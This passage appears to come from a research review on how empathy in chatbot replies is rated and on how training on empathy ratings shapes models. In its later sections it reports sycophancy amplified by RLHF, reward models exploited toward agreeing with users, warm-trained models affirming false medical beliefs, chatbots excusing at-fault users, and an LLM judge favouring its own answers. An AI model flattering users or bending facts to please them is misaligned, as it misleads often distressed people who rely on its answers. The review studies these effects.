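Chatbot replies are probably harder to tell apart. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues argue in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* that language models consistently follow a template that people like, using tactics such as validating feelings and paraphrasing. If every reply validates and paraphrases, raters lose many of the visible differences that helped the experts agree. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, cognitive empathy ratings had a standard deviation of 0.88 for GPT-4's advice and 1.17 for human advice. Part of that difference may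 be because GPT-4's scores were closer to the top of the scale.

When replies differ less in empathy, measured agreement falls even if the raters are just as careful. If we treat the experts' 0.58 as an ICC, differences between replies account for 58% of the variance in ratings and error accounts for 42%. If the variance between chatbot replies were half as large and the error stayed the same, the ICC would fall to $0.29/(0.29+0.42)$, or 0.41.

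Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found agreement well below that level. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with mental-health problems of varying severity and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to score all 360 replies on eight factors covering safety and quality. The ICCs ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. If these values are for a single rater, averaging the three psychiatrists' scores would raise the reliability only to between 0.22 and 0.56.

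The researchers drew on EPITOME and other scales when they designed the rubric, but these scores do not measure empathy alone. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, and least about replies on ADHD. Jafari and colleagues suggest that the psychiatrists tolerate different levels of risk and disagree about how directive a chatbot should be.

On one factor, Krippendorff's alpha for the psychiatrists' ratings was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues describe as structured disagreement worse than chance. Differences in severity can make alpha negative even when raters don't rank the replies in opposite orders. If three raters differ only in severity and all the replies are equally good, alpha is −0.5, because scores for the same reply differ more on average than scores drawn at random from the full set. The psychiatrists did differ consistently in severity, by up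 to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

Interviews showed that the three psychiatrists differed in more than how severely they scored. One psychiatrist put safety first, another valued keeping the user engaged, and the third gave weight to the user's culture. A reply that keeps a distressed person talking might satisfy the second psychiatrist but worry the first, who would rather it directed the person to emergency help. More detailed instructions could make them apply the rubric in the same way, but at least one of them would have to set aside a considered clinical view.

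LLM judges have agreed with experts on chatbot replies more closely than these results might suggest. In *Beyond Empathy* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash and human experts with clinical training scored 500 cases from several chatbots. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 for empathy and insight and 0.44 for safety and boundaries. The 0.59 is close to Gemini's weighted kappa of 0.60 on human replies, but rank correlation ignores differences in how harshly raters score, while weighted kappa counts them. Replies from several chatbots of different quality are also easier to rank than replies from a single good one.

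### When models agree with each other

Two LLM judges may agree because both rate a reply accurately, or because they learned from similar text and share the same rating tendencies, in which case the second judge adds little evidence. Their agreement alone cannot show which explanation is right.

*Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (Hasan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses essays that people wrote after reading news stories about harm to others. The writers rated their own empathy from 1 to 7, and two language models, Llama 3 and GPT-4, then rated the essays. The models agreed closely with each other (alpha 0.80) but poorly with the writers (0.27 for Llama and 0.19 for GPT-4). Hasan and colleagues take this as a sign that the writers' ratings are noisy, but a shared bias in the models would produce the same numbers.

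Three assessors, all of whom co-wrote the paper, compared the two ratings for the 20 essays on which the models and writers disagreed most. They did not know which rating came from a model. A majority preferred the model's rating in 18 cases, but the assessors were unanimous in only eight, and 46 of their 60 individual votes went to the model.

The two ratings also measured different things. The writers reported what they had felt, while the assessors chose the score that best fitted the empathy expressed in the essay. One writer gave the maximum score of 7 after writing a dry summary of a Chinese mining disaster, which the models rated below 2. That writer may have clicked carelessly, or may have been deeply moved but written a flat essay. In either case, assessors judging the empathy expressed in the essay would tend to choose the models' lower score.

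Hasan and colleagues' training experiment is a better test because they checked the results against ratings that no model had altered. They trained a small language model to predict the writers' ratings from the essays. In one set-up, its predictions for new essays had a correlation of 0.536 with the writers' ratings. The correlation rose to 0.589 when the researchers replaced training ratings with Llama's only where the two differed by more than four points, and fell to 0.483 when they replaced nearly all of them. Llama's ratings seem to have corrected some large errors, but replacing ratings that differed less seems to have discarded useful information. The test set had only 83 essays, so these findings are tentative.

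Kumar and colleagues' results allow a more direct check on shared bias because they include ratings by human experts. The three models' scores agreed with each other at a median alpha of about 0.6, close to Gemini's agreement with the experts. If the models agreed mainly because of habits the experts lacked, they would have agreed with each other much more than with the experts. Shared bias therefore cannot be the main reason for their agreement on most questions.

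However, the experts had helped to produce that agreement. The prompt told the models to validate feelings before solving problems and to ask permission before giving advice. A judge with those instructions would probably mark down the practical reply to the biopsy letter, because it goes straight to what the patient should do. The results show that a model can apply this school's standards, but not that it would use them without being told to or that the recipient would share them.

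The question about dismissing emotions is the clearest exception. Pairs of experts agreed on it at a median of 0.49, but in the supplement the three models' kappas with the experts were only 0.12, 0.11 and 0.14. Asking the models to reason step by step made the results slightly worse. The lowest alpha among the models on any question was 0.51, so they agreed with each other fairly well about which supporters were dismissive. A panel of all three would therefore have given stable scores but repeated the same mistake.

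The prompt may have contributed. It gives "We all need help sometimes" as an example of good support, which resembles the remark the experts found dismissive, "we all wish things were different". Both present the person's trouble as common, the first as a reason to accept help and the second as a reason to stop complaining. A judge needs the context to tell them apart.

*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* compares scores from four newer models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5) with those from 15 counselling experts on 18 simulated sessions in Japanese, in which AI systems played both counsellor and client. All four models gave higher scores than the experts for overall quality and for how well the counsellor had softened the client's arguments against change.

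A single model can also have its own bias. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), LLM judges generally agreed with medical specialists about which AI system gave the best answers, but they ranked the other systems differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, and its rankings had an average correlation of −0.20 with the specialists'. The judges also reported larger differences between systems than the specialists did. Those ratings concerned qualities such as accuracy and clinical usefulness, so the effect may differ in size for empathy. This self-preference is still a reason not to use a model as the only judge of its own compassion. Kumar and colleagues could not have detected it because every supporter in their conversations was human.

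## What recipients report and which source people choose

Communication experts agree with one another much more than crowdworkers agree with them, but neither group received the replies it rated. Kumar and colleagues could compare both groups' ratings with the recipients' in one of their four collections, Perceived Empathy, where the people who told their stories had also rated the replies.

### Predicting how the recipient felt

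Recipients answered the six Perceived Empathy questions on which experts and crowdworkers had to predict how the reply would make the person feel. The table gives the median weighted kappa across the six.

| Pairing | Median weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| One expert and another | 0.59 |
| Experts' median and Gemini | 0.60 |
| Experts' median and crowd | 0.18 |
| Crowd and recipients | 0.33 |
| Experts' median and recipients | 0.11 |

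The experts agreed well with each other and with Gemini, but they were worse than the crowd at predicting what recipients would report. This matters because the six questions ask how the reply would make the recipient feel, so the recipient's own answer is the closest thing to a correct one. It would matter less on a scale that asks whether a supporter dismissed someone's feelings, since an expert can reasonably say that happened even if the person didn't mind.

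The crowd did not do well either, and the difference between the two groups is uncertain, partly because the experts scored only 50 of these conversations. A correlation of 0.33 from 50 pairs has a standard error of about 0.13, and a kappa is unlikely to be much more precise. The six questions also overlap so heavily that they provide little more than one comparison.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd's advantage comes partly from generous scoring. Recipients mostly used the top three points of the seven-point scale, perhaps because it seems rude to mark down a stranger who tried to help. Crowdworkers also scored generously, so the two groups' scores could match even if they disagreed about which replies were better. Alternatively, the experts may apply a standard the recipients don't share. For example, an expert might predict that the practical reply to the biopsy letter would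 leave the patient feeling unseen because it goes straight to instructions, when the patient might feel cared for because somebody finally explained what to do in the morning.

Separating these explanations requires a statistic that ignores generosity. Quadratically weighted kappa depends on the correlation $r$ between two sets of scores, their standard deviations $s_x$ and $s_y$, and the gap between their averages:

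$$\kappa_w = \frac{2\,r\,s_x s_y}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2}$$

Suppose the crowd's and the experts' scores both correlate with the recipients' at 0.33, and all the scores are equally spread out. The crowd's kappa is 0.33 if its average matches the recipients', while the experts' kappa falls to 0.11 if their average is two standard deviations lower. Generosity alone could explain the result, but only if the gap in averages is very large. Comparing the correlations would show how much of the difference generosity explains, but Kumar and colleagues published only kappas for this comparison.

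A better test would give each recipient two replies to their own problem, one that experts had scored high and one that experts had scored low, and ask which the recipient would rather have received. Politeness can raise the ratings of both replies, but the recipient would still have to choose one. If recipients usually chose the reply that experts scored higher, the two groups would share a standard, and the low kappa would mostly reflect inflated scores. If recipients often chose the other reply, the experts would be measuring something that recipients value less.

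### Choosing a person, then rating the machine higher

Outside a study, people usually decide whom to ask before they read any answer. Wenger and colleagues studied that decision in four experiments. Participants chose between a human and an AI, received a reply that really came from the source they had picked, and rated it on a seven-point scale. In the table, "mostly AI" means a participant chose the AI in more than half of their decisions.

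| Participants | Situations | Choices for the human | Participants who chose mostly AI | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 online workers | Imagined | 57.1% | 25% | 0.89 |
| 196 students | Imagined | 57.8% | 16% | 0.83 for empathy, 0.84 for feeling heard |
| 195 students | Imagined | 62.1% | 11% | 0.18 for empathy, 0.21 for feeling heard |
| 148 online workers | Their own | 58.4% | 26% | 0.26 for both |

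In every experiment, people preferred the human but rated the AI higher, which Wenger and colleagues call the AI empathy choice paradox. The size of the AI's lead in ratings depended heavily on who wrote the human replies. Five undergraduate research assistants wrote them in the first two experiments. The third used the selected online writers and crisis-line volunteers from Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments, and most of the AI's lead disappeared.

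In the fourth and most realistic experiment, participants described six situations from their own lives in which they would have liked empathy, and chose either a human or the AI to respond to each. The researchers then picked one situation for which the participant had chosen a human and one for which they had chosen the AI. For each participant, a different online worker answered the first and GPT-4o answered the second. When participants returned to rate the responses, they still rated the AI's higher on empathy and on feeling heard.

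A 58% preference for humans is mild, and the minority of students who mostly chose AI in the second experiment may not have liked AI any more than the others did. If every student had picked the human with the same probability, 0.578, in each of twenty rounds, chance alone would have given 69% of students a human majority, 14% a tie and 18% an AI majority. The actual figures were 69%, 14% and 16%.

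Stable differences between people account for about 15% of the variation in which source they choose for their own troubles, compared with 1% in the second experiment. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron says that some people do want AI empathy, and that frequent AI users did not tend to choose it more often.

Participants also thought that more effort had gone into the AI's replies than into the human ones, by between 0.23 and 0.78 points. This fits poorly with Perry's view that people value human empathy because it is demanding to give. In the same interview, Wenger acknowledges that participants may have answered the effort question as if the AI were a person. Perceived effort was also more closely tied to the ratings of human replies. In the second experiment, a one-point increase in perceived effort was associated with a 1.00-point increase in rated empathy for human replies and a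 0.59-point increase for AI replies.

The choices and the ratings may have measured different things. The main ratings covered how caring the reply was and how it made the recipient feel. The AI did not reliably outscore good human writers on connection with the responder or on authenticity. Someone who wants contact with another person can therefore choose the human even if they think the AI writes better.

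### Who supplies the AI ratings

These experiments have a selection problem, because every AI rating comes from someone who had just chosen AI. In the third experiment, 13 of the 195 students never chose AI, so they gave no AI ratings. In the fourth, the comparison of ratings covers only about 119 of the 140 people who returned, apparently because the rest had chosen the same source for all six situations. Wenger and colleagues compared each person's ratings of AI replies with the same person's ratings of human replies, which controls for how generously each person rates but not for differences between situations. A person might pick the AI for an embarrassing problem and a human for a bereavement, and a good reply to the embarrassing problem may be easier to write.

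Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, dealt with this by separating the partner people preferred from the partner they got. In two experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them a partner, told them which kind it was, and let them exchange messages for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The main analysis covers 944 people.

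| First choice | Talked to AI | Talked to a human |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 358 | 258 |
| Human | 171 | 157 |

Among people who had chosen AI, those who got it rated their partner's empathy 0.72 points higher than those who got a human did. Among people who had chosen a human, empathy ratings were not significantly higher for the AI. Shi and colleagues tested the difference between the two groups directly and found it significant for empathy, enjoyment, satisfaction and the wish to continue.

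If the researchers had given everyone the partner they wanted, they would have compared how people who chose AI rated the AI with how people who chose a human rated the human. The AI leads by 0.78 in that comparison, which would have looked like a general advantage even though people who wanted a human saw no clear difference in empathy. The choice effect may also help explain why Yin's recipients felt equally heard by correctly labelled humans and AIs, since none of them had picked their source.

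The paper's title slightly overstates the case. People who had wanted a human partner were still 0.52 points more satisfied with an AI than with a human. But the human partners were other participants with no training, so a counsellor or a friend would have been a harder test for the AI. The researchers also gave an AI to anyone they could not pair with a person within three minutes.

An LLM judge found no difference in empathy between the AI's messages to people who had wanted it and its messages to people who had not. If the judge was right, recipients scored equally empathic messages differently depending on what they had wanted beforehand. Third-party raters want nothing from the exchange, so they cannot reproduce that part of a recipient's judgment.

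In these two experiments and an earlier survey, between 63% and 76% of participants chose the AI, whereas Wenger and colleagues' participants leaned towards humans. Shi and colleagues suggest that people worry more about being judged in a live conversation with a stranger than when they receive a single written reply. Those who chose AI did expect it to be much less judgmental than a person. The researchers also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which the question did not say that the human would be a stranger. When asked about each option separately at the start, 82% said they would choose a human for personal issues and 25% said they would choose an AI. The share of people who prefer AI therefore depends a great deal on which human they have in mind.

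Talking to an AI also changes which source people choose. After the five-minute conversations, 70% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. The shift occurred even among people who had first asked for a human. In the 28-day trial, participants talked to ChatGPT every day. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would take personal issues to an AI rose from 32% to 43%, and the share who would take them to a human fell from 83% to 72%. Neither share changed much among those assigned non-personal topics.

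### What happens after weeks of conversation

People might increasingly prefer AI because the conversations help them, or because the conversations are pleasant and easy to start. Studies that measure loneliness and mood over time can help distinguish these explanations.

Chatbots do well in short studies. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues studied people who talked to chatbots designed to be friendly and caring. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of work on such companions, loneliness fell for a while after the conversations, about as much as after talking to a human stranger and more than after watching YouTube or writing in a journal. The Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes the researchers' conclusion that feeling heard explains how much loneliness fell. This is the best evidence that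 a recipient's rating can reflect a benefit, though people whose mood has improved may also be more likely to say they felt heard.

In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) assigned 296 first-semester university students to text another first-year student, chat with a supportive bot called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did and that students felt less negative after chatting with it than after journaling. But Sam was no better than journaling at easing loneliness. Only the students who texted a person were less lonely at the end, by around nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

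Li thinks the chatbot conversations lacked the chance to give something back, since students returned support more often when talking to a person. The design leaves room for another explanation, because *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that the paired students had briefly met in person beforehand and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. The researchers also caution that the chatbot did not make anyone lonelier and might help people with fewer chances to meet others.

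A much larger French trial had worse results. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. Loneliness and depressive feelings rose in the AI group, and life satisfaction fell. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the sample as 12,365 adults and reports that the AI group enjoyed the conversations. But people in that group also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family, so the conversations may have done harm by replacing human company, however kind the replies were.

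The French participants did not choose their assignment, and some presumably would never have confided in a chatbot. Given the results of Shi and colleagues, the effect might be milder for people who want to confide in one. Observational studies follow people who made that choice, and their results are not reassuring. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, summarises the result as a possible circle in which lonely people turn to chatbots and may then become lonelier. Because participants were not randomly assigned, some other change in their lives could explain both the chatbot use and the loneliness.

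The chatbot's purpose may matter too. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a six-week study in which students assigned a wellness-oriented companion reported better well-being than students without it.

Across these trials, favorable first impressions were not always followed by good outcomes. The group averages cannot show whether a person's first rating predicted how that person fared, because the French participants who enjoyed the conversations most may have been the ones whose loneliness rose least. Testing this would require recording each person's early ratings and following the same people for weeks.

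### Three measures that can disagree

In Li's trial with students, the rankings differed by measure. Sam's messages ranked first for expressed empathy, and Sam eased negative mood better than the journal did, but the human partner reduced loneliness the most. UBC reports that when the study ended, the students who had texted a person were the most likely to continue, followed by those who had chatted with Sam and then those who had kept a journal.

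How a person rates a reply, how it makes them feel, and whom they choose to turn to are three different things. The patient with the biopsy letter could rate the chatbot's warm reply 5 out of 5, still lie awake, and call a nurse the next morning. None of these reactions would be a mistake, but a researcher who recorded only one of them could rank the chatbot above or below the nurse, depending on which one they recorded.

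## What disagreement does to a model trained on empathy ratings

Training a chatbot on one of these measures changes how it replies to everyone. The raters' disagreement affects the chatbot in two steps, first when the developer fits the reward model to their ratings and then when the chatbot trains on the reward model's scores.

### From a 70–30 split to one kind of reply

Suppose raters compare the two replies to the biopsy letter, and 70% of their judgments favor the warm, validating reply over the short practical one. Developers commonly fit such data with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each reply a score $u$ and turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, write it as

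$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

The fitting procedure looks for the scores that make the recorded judgments most likely. With one pair of replies it has a single number to find, the gap $d$ between the warm reply's score and the practical reply's. It minimises

$$L(d) = -0.7 \ln \sigma(d) - 0.3 \ln\bigl(1 - \sigma(d)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

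Here $\sigma(d)$ is the predicted probability that a rater picks the warm reply. The loss is lowest when the prediction equals the observed 70%, so $d = \ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85.

Two different groups of raters could produce this reward gap of 0.85. In the first, every rater is torn and picks the warm reply 70% of the time. In the second, 70% of raters always pick it and 30% never do. If each person judges the pair once, the data are identical. Asking everyone twice would distinguish the groups, because raters in the first would repeat their initial answer 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), while raters in the second would always repeat it. But a standard reward model has no input for who made each judgment, so it would still fit a gap of 0.85 for both groups.

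In the second step, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original chatbot, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and multiplied by a weight $\beta$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives a derivation of the best possible solution under that penalty:

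$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The original chatbot gives reply $y$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the trained one gives it with probability $\pi^*(y)$, $r(y)$ is the reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the expression for the warm reply by the one for the practical reply removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{warm})}{\pi^*(\text{practical})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{warm})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{practical})} \times e^{d/\beta}$$

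If the original chatbot was equally likely to give either reply and $\beta$ is 0.1, the ratio is $(0.7/0.3)^{10} = e^{8.47}$, or about 4,800 to 1.

| KL penalty $\beta$ | Odds of the warm reply after training | Share of warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 69 to 1 | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | 4,800 to 1 | 99.98% |

Only the first row keeps the raters' split. With a weaker penalty, the chatbot responds in nearly the same way every time, even though the raters disagreed. The exact odds should not be taken literally, because real training stops short of this optimum and a chatbot chooses among countless wordings. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model but does not avoid the problem. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this method builds the same KL constraint into its loss function.

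The effect of a chatbot always sending the warm reply depends on which group of raters the developer had. Torn raters lose little, since each would have picked that reply most of the time. If the raters are divided, the same 30% get the reply they dislike every time.

### Random errors fade and shared ones do not

More data reduces sampling error. With ten judgments, the standard error of the 0.85 gap is about 0.69, so the developer can hardly tell which reply raters prefer. With 1,000 judgments, it falls to 0.07. Careless clicking causes a different error, shrinking the gap without reversing it. If a fifth of the judgments were random, the warm reply would win 66% of the time and the gap would fall to 0.66.

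Collecting more data does not remove a bias that raters share. Suppose two replies are equally empathetic, but 60% of raters pick the longer one because they like length. The fitted gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the trained chatbot favors the longer reply by about 58 to 1. A mild preference that would barely show in a table of average ratings would therefore determine the length of almost every reply.

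The crowdworkers' inflated scores would not affect comparisons between replies if every reply got the same extra point. But if the crowdworkers inflated only some scores, for instance because they read a dismissive remark as validation, the reward model would score dismissive remarks too high relative to other remarks, and training would make the chatbot produce more of them.

Favoring replies that agree with the user is probably the best-studied bias that raters share. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models learn to give higher scores to replies that mirror the user's views, and that training then exploits this. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the same process, in which biased comparisons produce a biased reward, and training on that reward makes the chatbot agree more than it did before. A rater judging empathy has an extra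 reason to reward agreement, because telling people that they are right is an easy way to make them feel understood.

### When the reward model cannot see who is judging

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. A rater's identity is one example, and so are the rater's mood and reading of the instructions. They prove that, with enough data and every pair compared equally often, standard preference learning ranks replies by their Borda count:

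$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of replies that raters compared. The Borda count, an old voting rule, is a reply's average chance of winning a comparison.

Borda count doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one reply to another. Suppose 70% of patients would rate the warm reply 4 and the practical one 3.5, while the other 30% would rate them 1 and 5. The practical reply has the higher average, 3.95 against 3.10, but the warm reply wins 70% of comparisons, so training on comparisons favors it. Fitting the ratings directly with ordinary regression would favor the practical reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

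The ranking also depends on which other replies are in the pool. If two curt replies to the biopsy question are added, the 70% rank the warm reply first, then the practical one, then the curt ones. The 30% dislike gushing, so they rank the practical reply first and the warm one last. The warm reply wins 70% of comparisons against each of the other three replies, so its average is 70%. The practical reply wins 30% against the warm one and 100% against each curt one, so its average is 77%. The practical reply now scores higher, although 70% of raters still prefer the warm one when comparing the two directly. A developer could therefore reverse the chatbot's behaviour by adding or removing poor drafts, without any rater changing their mind.

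Raters can therefore gain by misreporting their preferences. Someone who likes the practical reply best and the warm one second could help the practical reply by ranking the warm one last. Paid raters may have little reason to do this, but users who rate a chatbot's replies to their own problems have a stake in how it answers next time.

Hidden context is harmless if it adds the same kind of random variation to every reply, because preference learning then ranks replies by their average value. That is unlikely to hold for empathy, since an effusive reply may divide readers while a bland one gets similar scores from nearly everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, however many it has, because a forced choice does not record how strongly a person prefers the chosen reply.

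### Training a model to be warm

If a majority of raters favor warm replies, training on their judgments will make a chatbot warmer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what else might change. They fine-tuned models on examples of warm replies, with no reward or rater disagreement involved, so their study shows the harm warmth can do but not how raters' scores produce warmth.

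The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* describes training five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on replies rewritten to be warmer. The researchers took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one while keeping its meaning. The instructions included validating the user's feelings, offering reassurance and writing as if to a trusted friend. Human raters rated the trained models as warmer than the originals.

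The researchers then tested both versions of each model on questions with checkable answers about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models had higher error rates on all four sets, by 4.9 percentage points on trivia and 8.6 on medicine. GPT-4o scored the answers, and the researchers checked its scoring against human annotations. They also added sentences to the same questions that expressed the user's feelings or a false belief.

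| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| An expression of admiration or deference | 5.2 points |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The increase of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract is above the average for any of the four question sets, so it presumably describes the worst-affected models and conditions. The pattern in the table still matters for empathy, because the people most likely to want a warm reply are often sad, and frightened people often believe something false. In an example on the Oxford Internet Institute's project page for the study (2026), most models label the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack a hoax, while a warm model describes coughing as "an interesting response".

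Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but their error rates were still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. They scored about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same replies, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original's to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training it to be.

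The study suggests that warmth and accommodation often go together in human writing, so a model that learns one picks up the other. If so, a developer could weaken the link by training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. The study covers only one training method, so the published title's cautious "can reduce" fits it better than the preprint's "makes them less reliable".

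Rewarding a model only for empathy would not counter these errors. A rater who scores only how caring a reply is has no reason to mark down a wrong answer, and a lay rater may not notice that the answer is wrong.

### Rewards from simulated patients and friends

Since 2025, several teams have trained chatbots directly on a score for empathy. In *RLVER*, a Tencent project, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a language model to play the user. This simulated user had a persona, a problem and a hidden intention, and it updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each reply. The reward was the final score divided by 100. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 scenarios.

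The trained chatbot's score on a benchmark of supportive conversations rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.4. But by default DeepSeek-V3 simulated the users in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from the chatbot adapting to that model in particular. When a different team ran the chatbot on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence with an LLM judge, it scored 61.8, compared with 60.1 before training. The two tests cover different situations, but the much smaller gain on EQ-Bench3 suggests that much of the improvement was specific to the simulator.

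"Verifiable", the V in RLVER, means that a reader can trace how the simulator reached its score, not that a recipient confirmed it. The RLVER paper cites strong correlations of the simulator's scores with an established relationship questionnaire and with ratings of single replies. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025), which introduced the simulator, also reports that the scores match the simulated user's inner thoughts, but this match is weak evidence because the same simulator produces both.

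During training, the chatbot praised users more and used much more of what Wang, Ma and colleagues call deep empathy, while advice stayed rare. They see this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, and they show that longer replies do not explain the gains. Yet their deep empathy category includes agreeing with the user's view and telling a story about oneself, though a chatbot has no life to tell stories about. Talking about oneself is also a fault on Lend an Ear, one of the scales the communication experts used. The experts might therefore have given lower scores to some of the behaviour that this training rewarded.

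Scores were also lower when the team trained with a more reserved and demanding simulated user. The best model reached 66.4 instead of 79.2, and a version that did not write out its reasoning before replying fell from 61.7 to 19.8.

Later projects changed the source of the reward. *Empathy-R1* (2025) is about long answers to people seeking mental-health support, and *Echo-N1* (2025) is about emotional conversation more generally. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scored each reply from several points of view, and *MICA* (2026) extended the simulated user to judge every turn.

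| Project | What supplies the reward | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|---|
| RLVER | A language model playing the user | The user feels good when the conversation ends |
| *Empathy-R1* | A trained reward model and a format check | A good answer that follows a set structure |
| *Echo-N1* | A trained LLM judge with a reference answer | The judge finds the reply empathetic |
| PERM | GPT-4o-mini as supporter, recipient and bystander | All three points of view score well |
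| *MICA* | A simulated user and an LLM judge | Each reply reduces the user's unmet needs |

In all five, a model supplies the score during training. PERM has the clearest check against people. Its reward is the harmonic mean of three scores: how well the reply understands the person, how well it expresses that understanding, and how the recipient would take it. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a harmonic mean of 0.54, so high scores on the first two cannot make up for a low score on the third. A bystander score then penalises flattery and repetition. Removing that penalty raised the chatbot's warmth score from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20 but lowered its overall score from 66.6 to 64.9, so a developer who tracked only warmth would have thought the change had helped.

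Wang, Zheng and colleagues also asked 68 people to compare replies without knowing which system had produced them. For empathy on everyday situations, they preferred PERM's replies to the original model's 62.5% of the time. They preferred PERM's replies to those of a chatbot trained on a general-purpose reward model in exactly half of the empathy comparisons on everyday situations and two-thirds on harder ones. The 70% in the paper's abstract is therefore near the top of its results. GPT-4o-mini plays all three roles, so a bias in it could affect all three scores at once.

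### Users who want different things

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested what happens when simulated users want different things and the chatbot cannot see what each one wants. In RLVER's set of users, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied that share from zero to 50% and kept the rest of the training the same. They then gave each chatbot 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in half of the posts.

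The original chatbot told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. Chatbots trained without validation-seeking users did so for 34% to 36%. This share rose by about three or four percentage points for every ten percentage points of validation-seeking users in the mix, depending on which of two LLM judges labelled the replies. Two human annotators labelled 150 of the replies, and the judges matched them closely where the annotators agreed (kappas of 0.92 and 0.93).

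The chatbot might have lost track of who was at fault, or it might have kept track and set a lower bar for taking the poster's side. The researchers separated these possibilities with two measures from signal-detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr]$$

$H$ is the share of blameless posters the chatbot sides with, $F$ is the share of at-fault posters it sides with, and $z$ converts a share into its position on a normal curve. A high $d'$ means the chatbot treats the two groups differently, and a low $c$ means it sides with people readily. For the original chatbot, $H$ was 0.61 and $F$ was 0.34, which gives a $d'$ of 0.69. Raising the share of validation-seekers by 50 percentage points lowered $c$ by 0.46 on one judge's labels and 0.69 on the other's, while $d'$ did not fall. If $d'$ stayed at 0.69, the 0.46 drop in $c$ would raise $H$ to about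 0.77 and $F$ to about 0.52.

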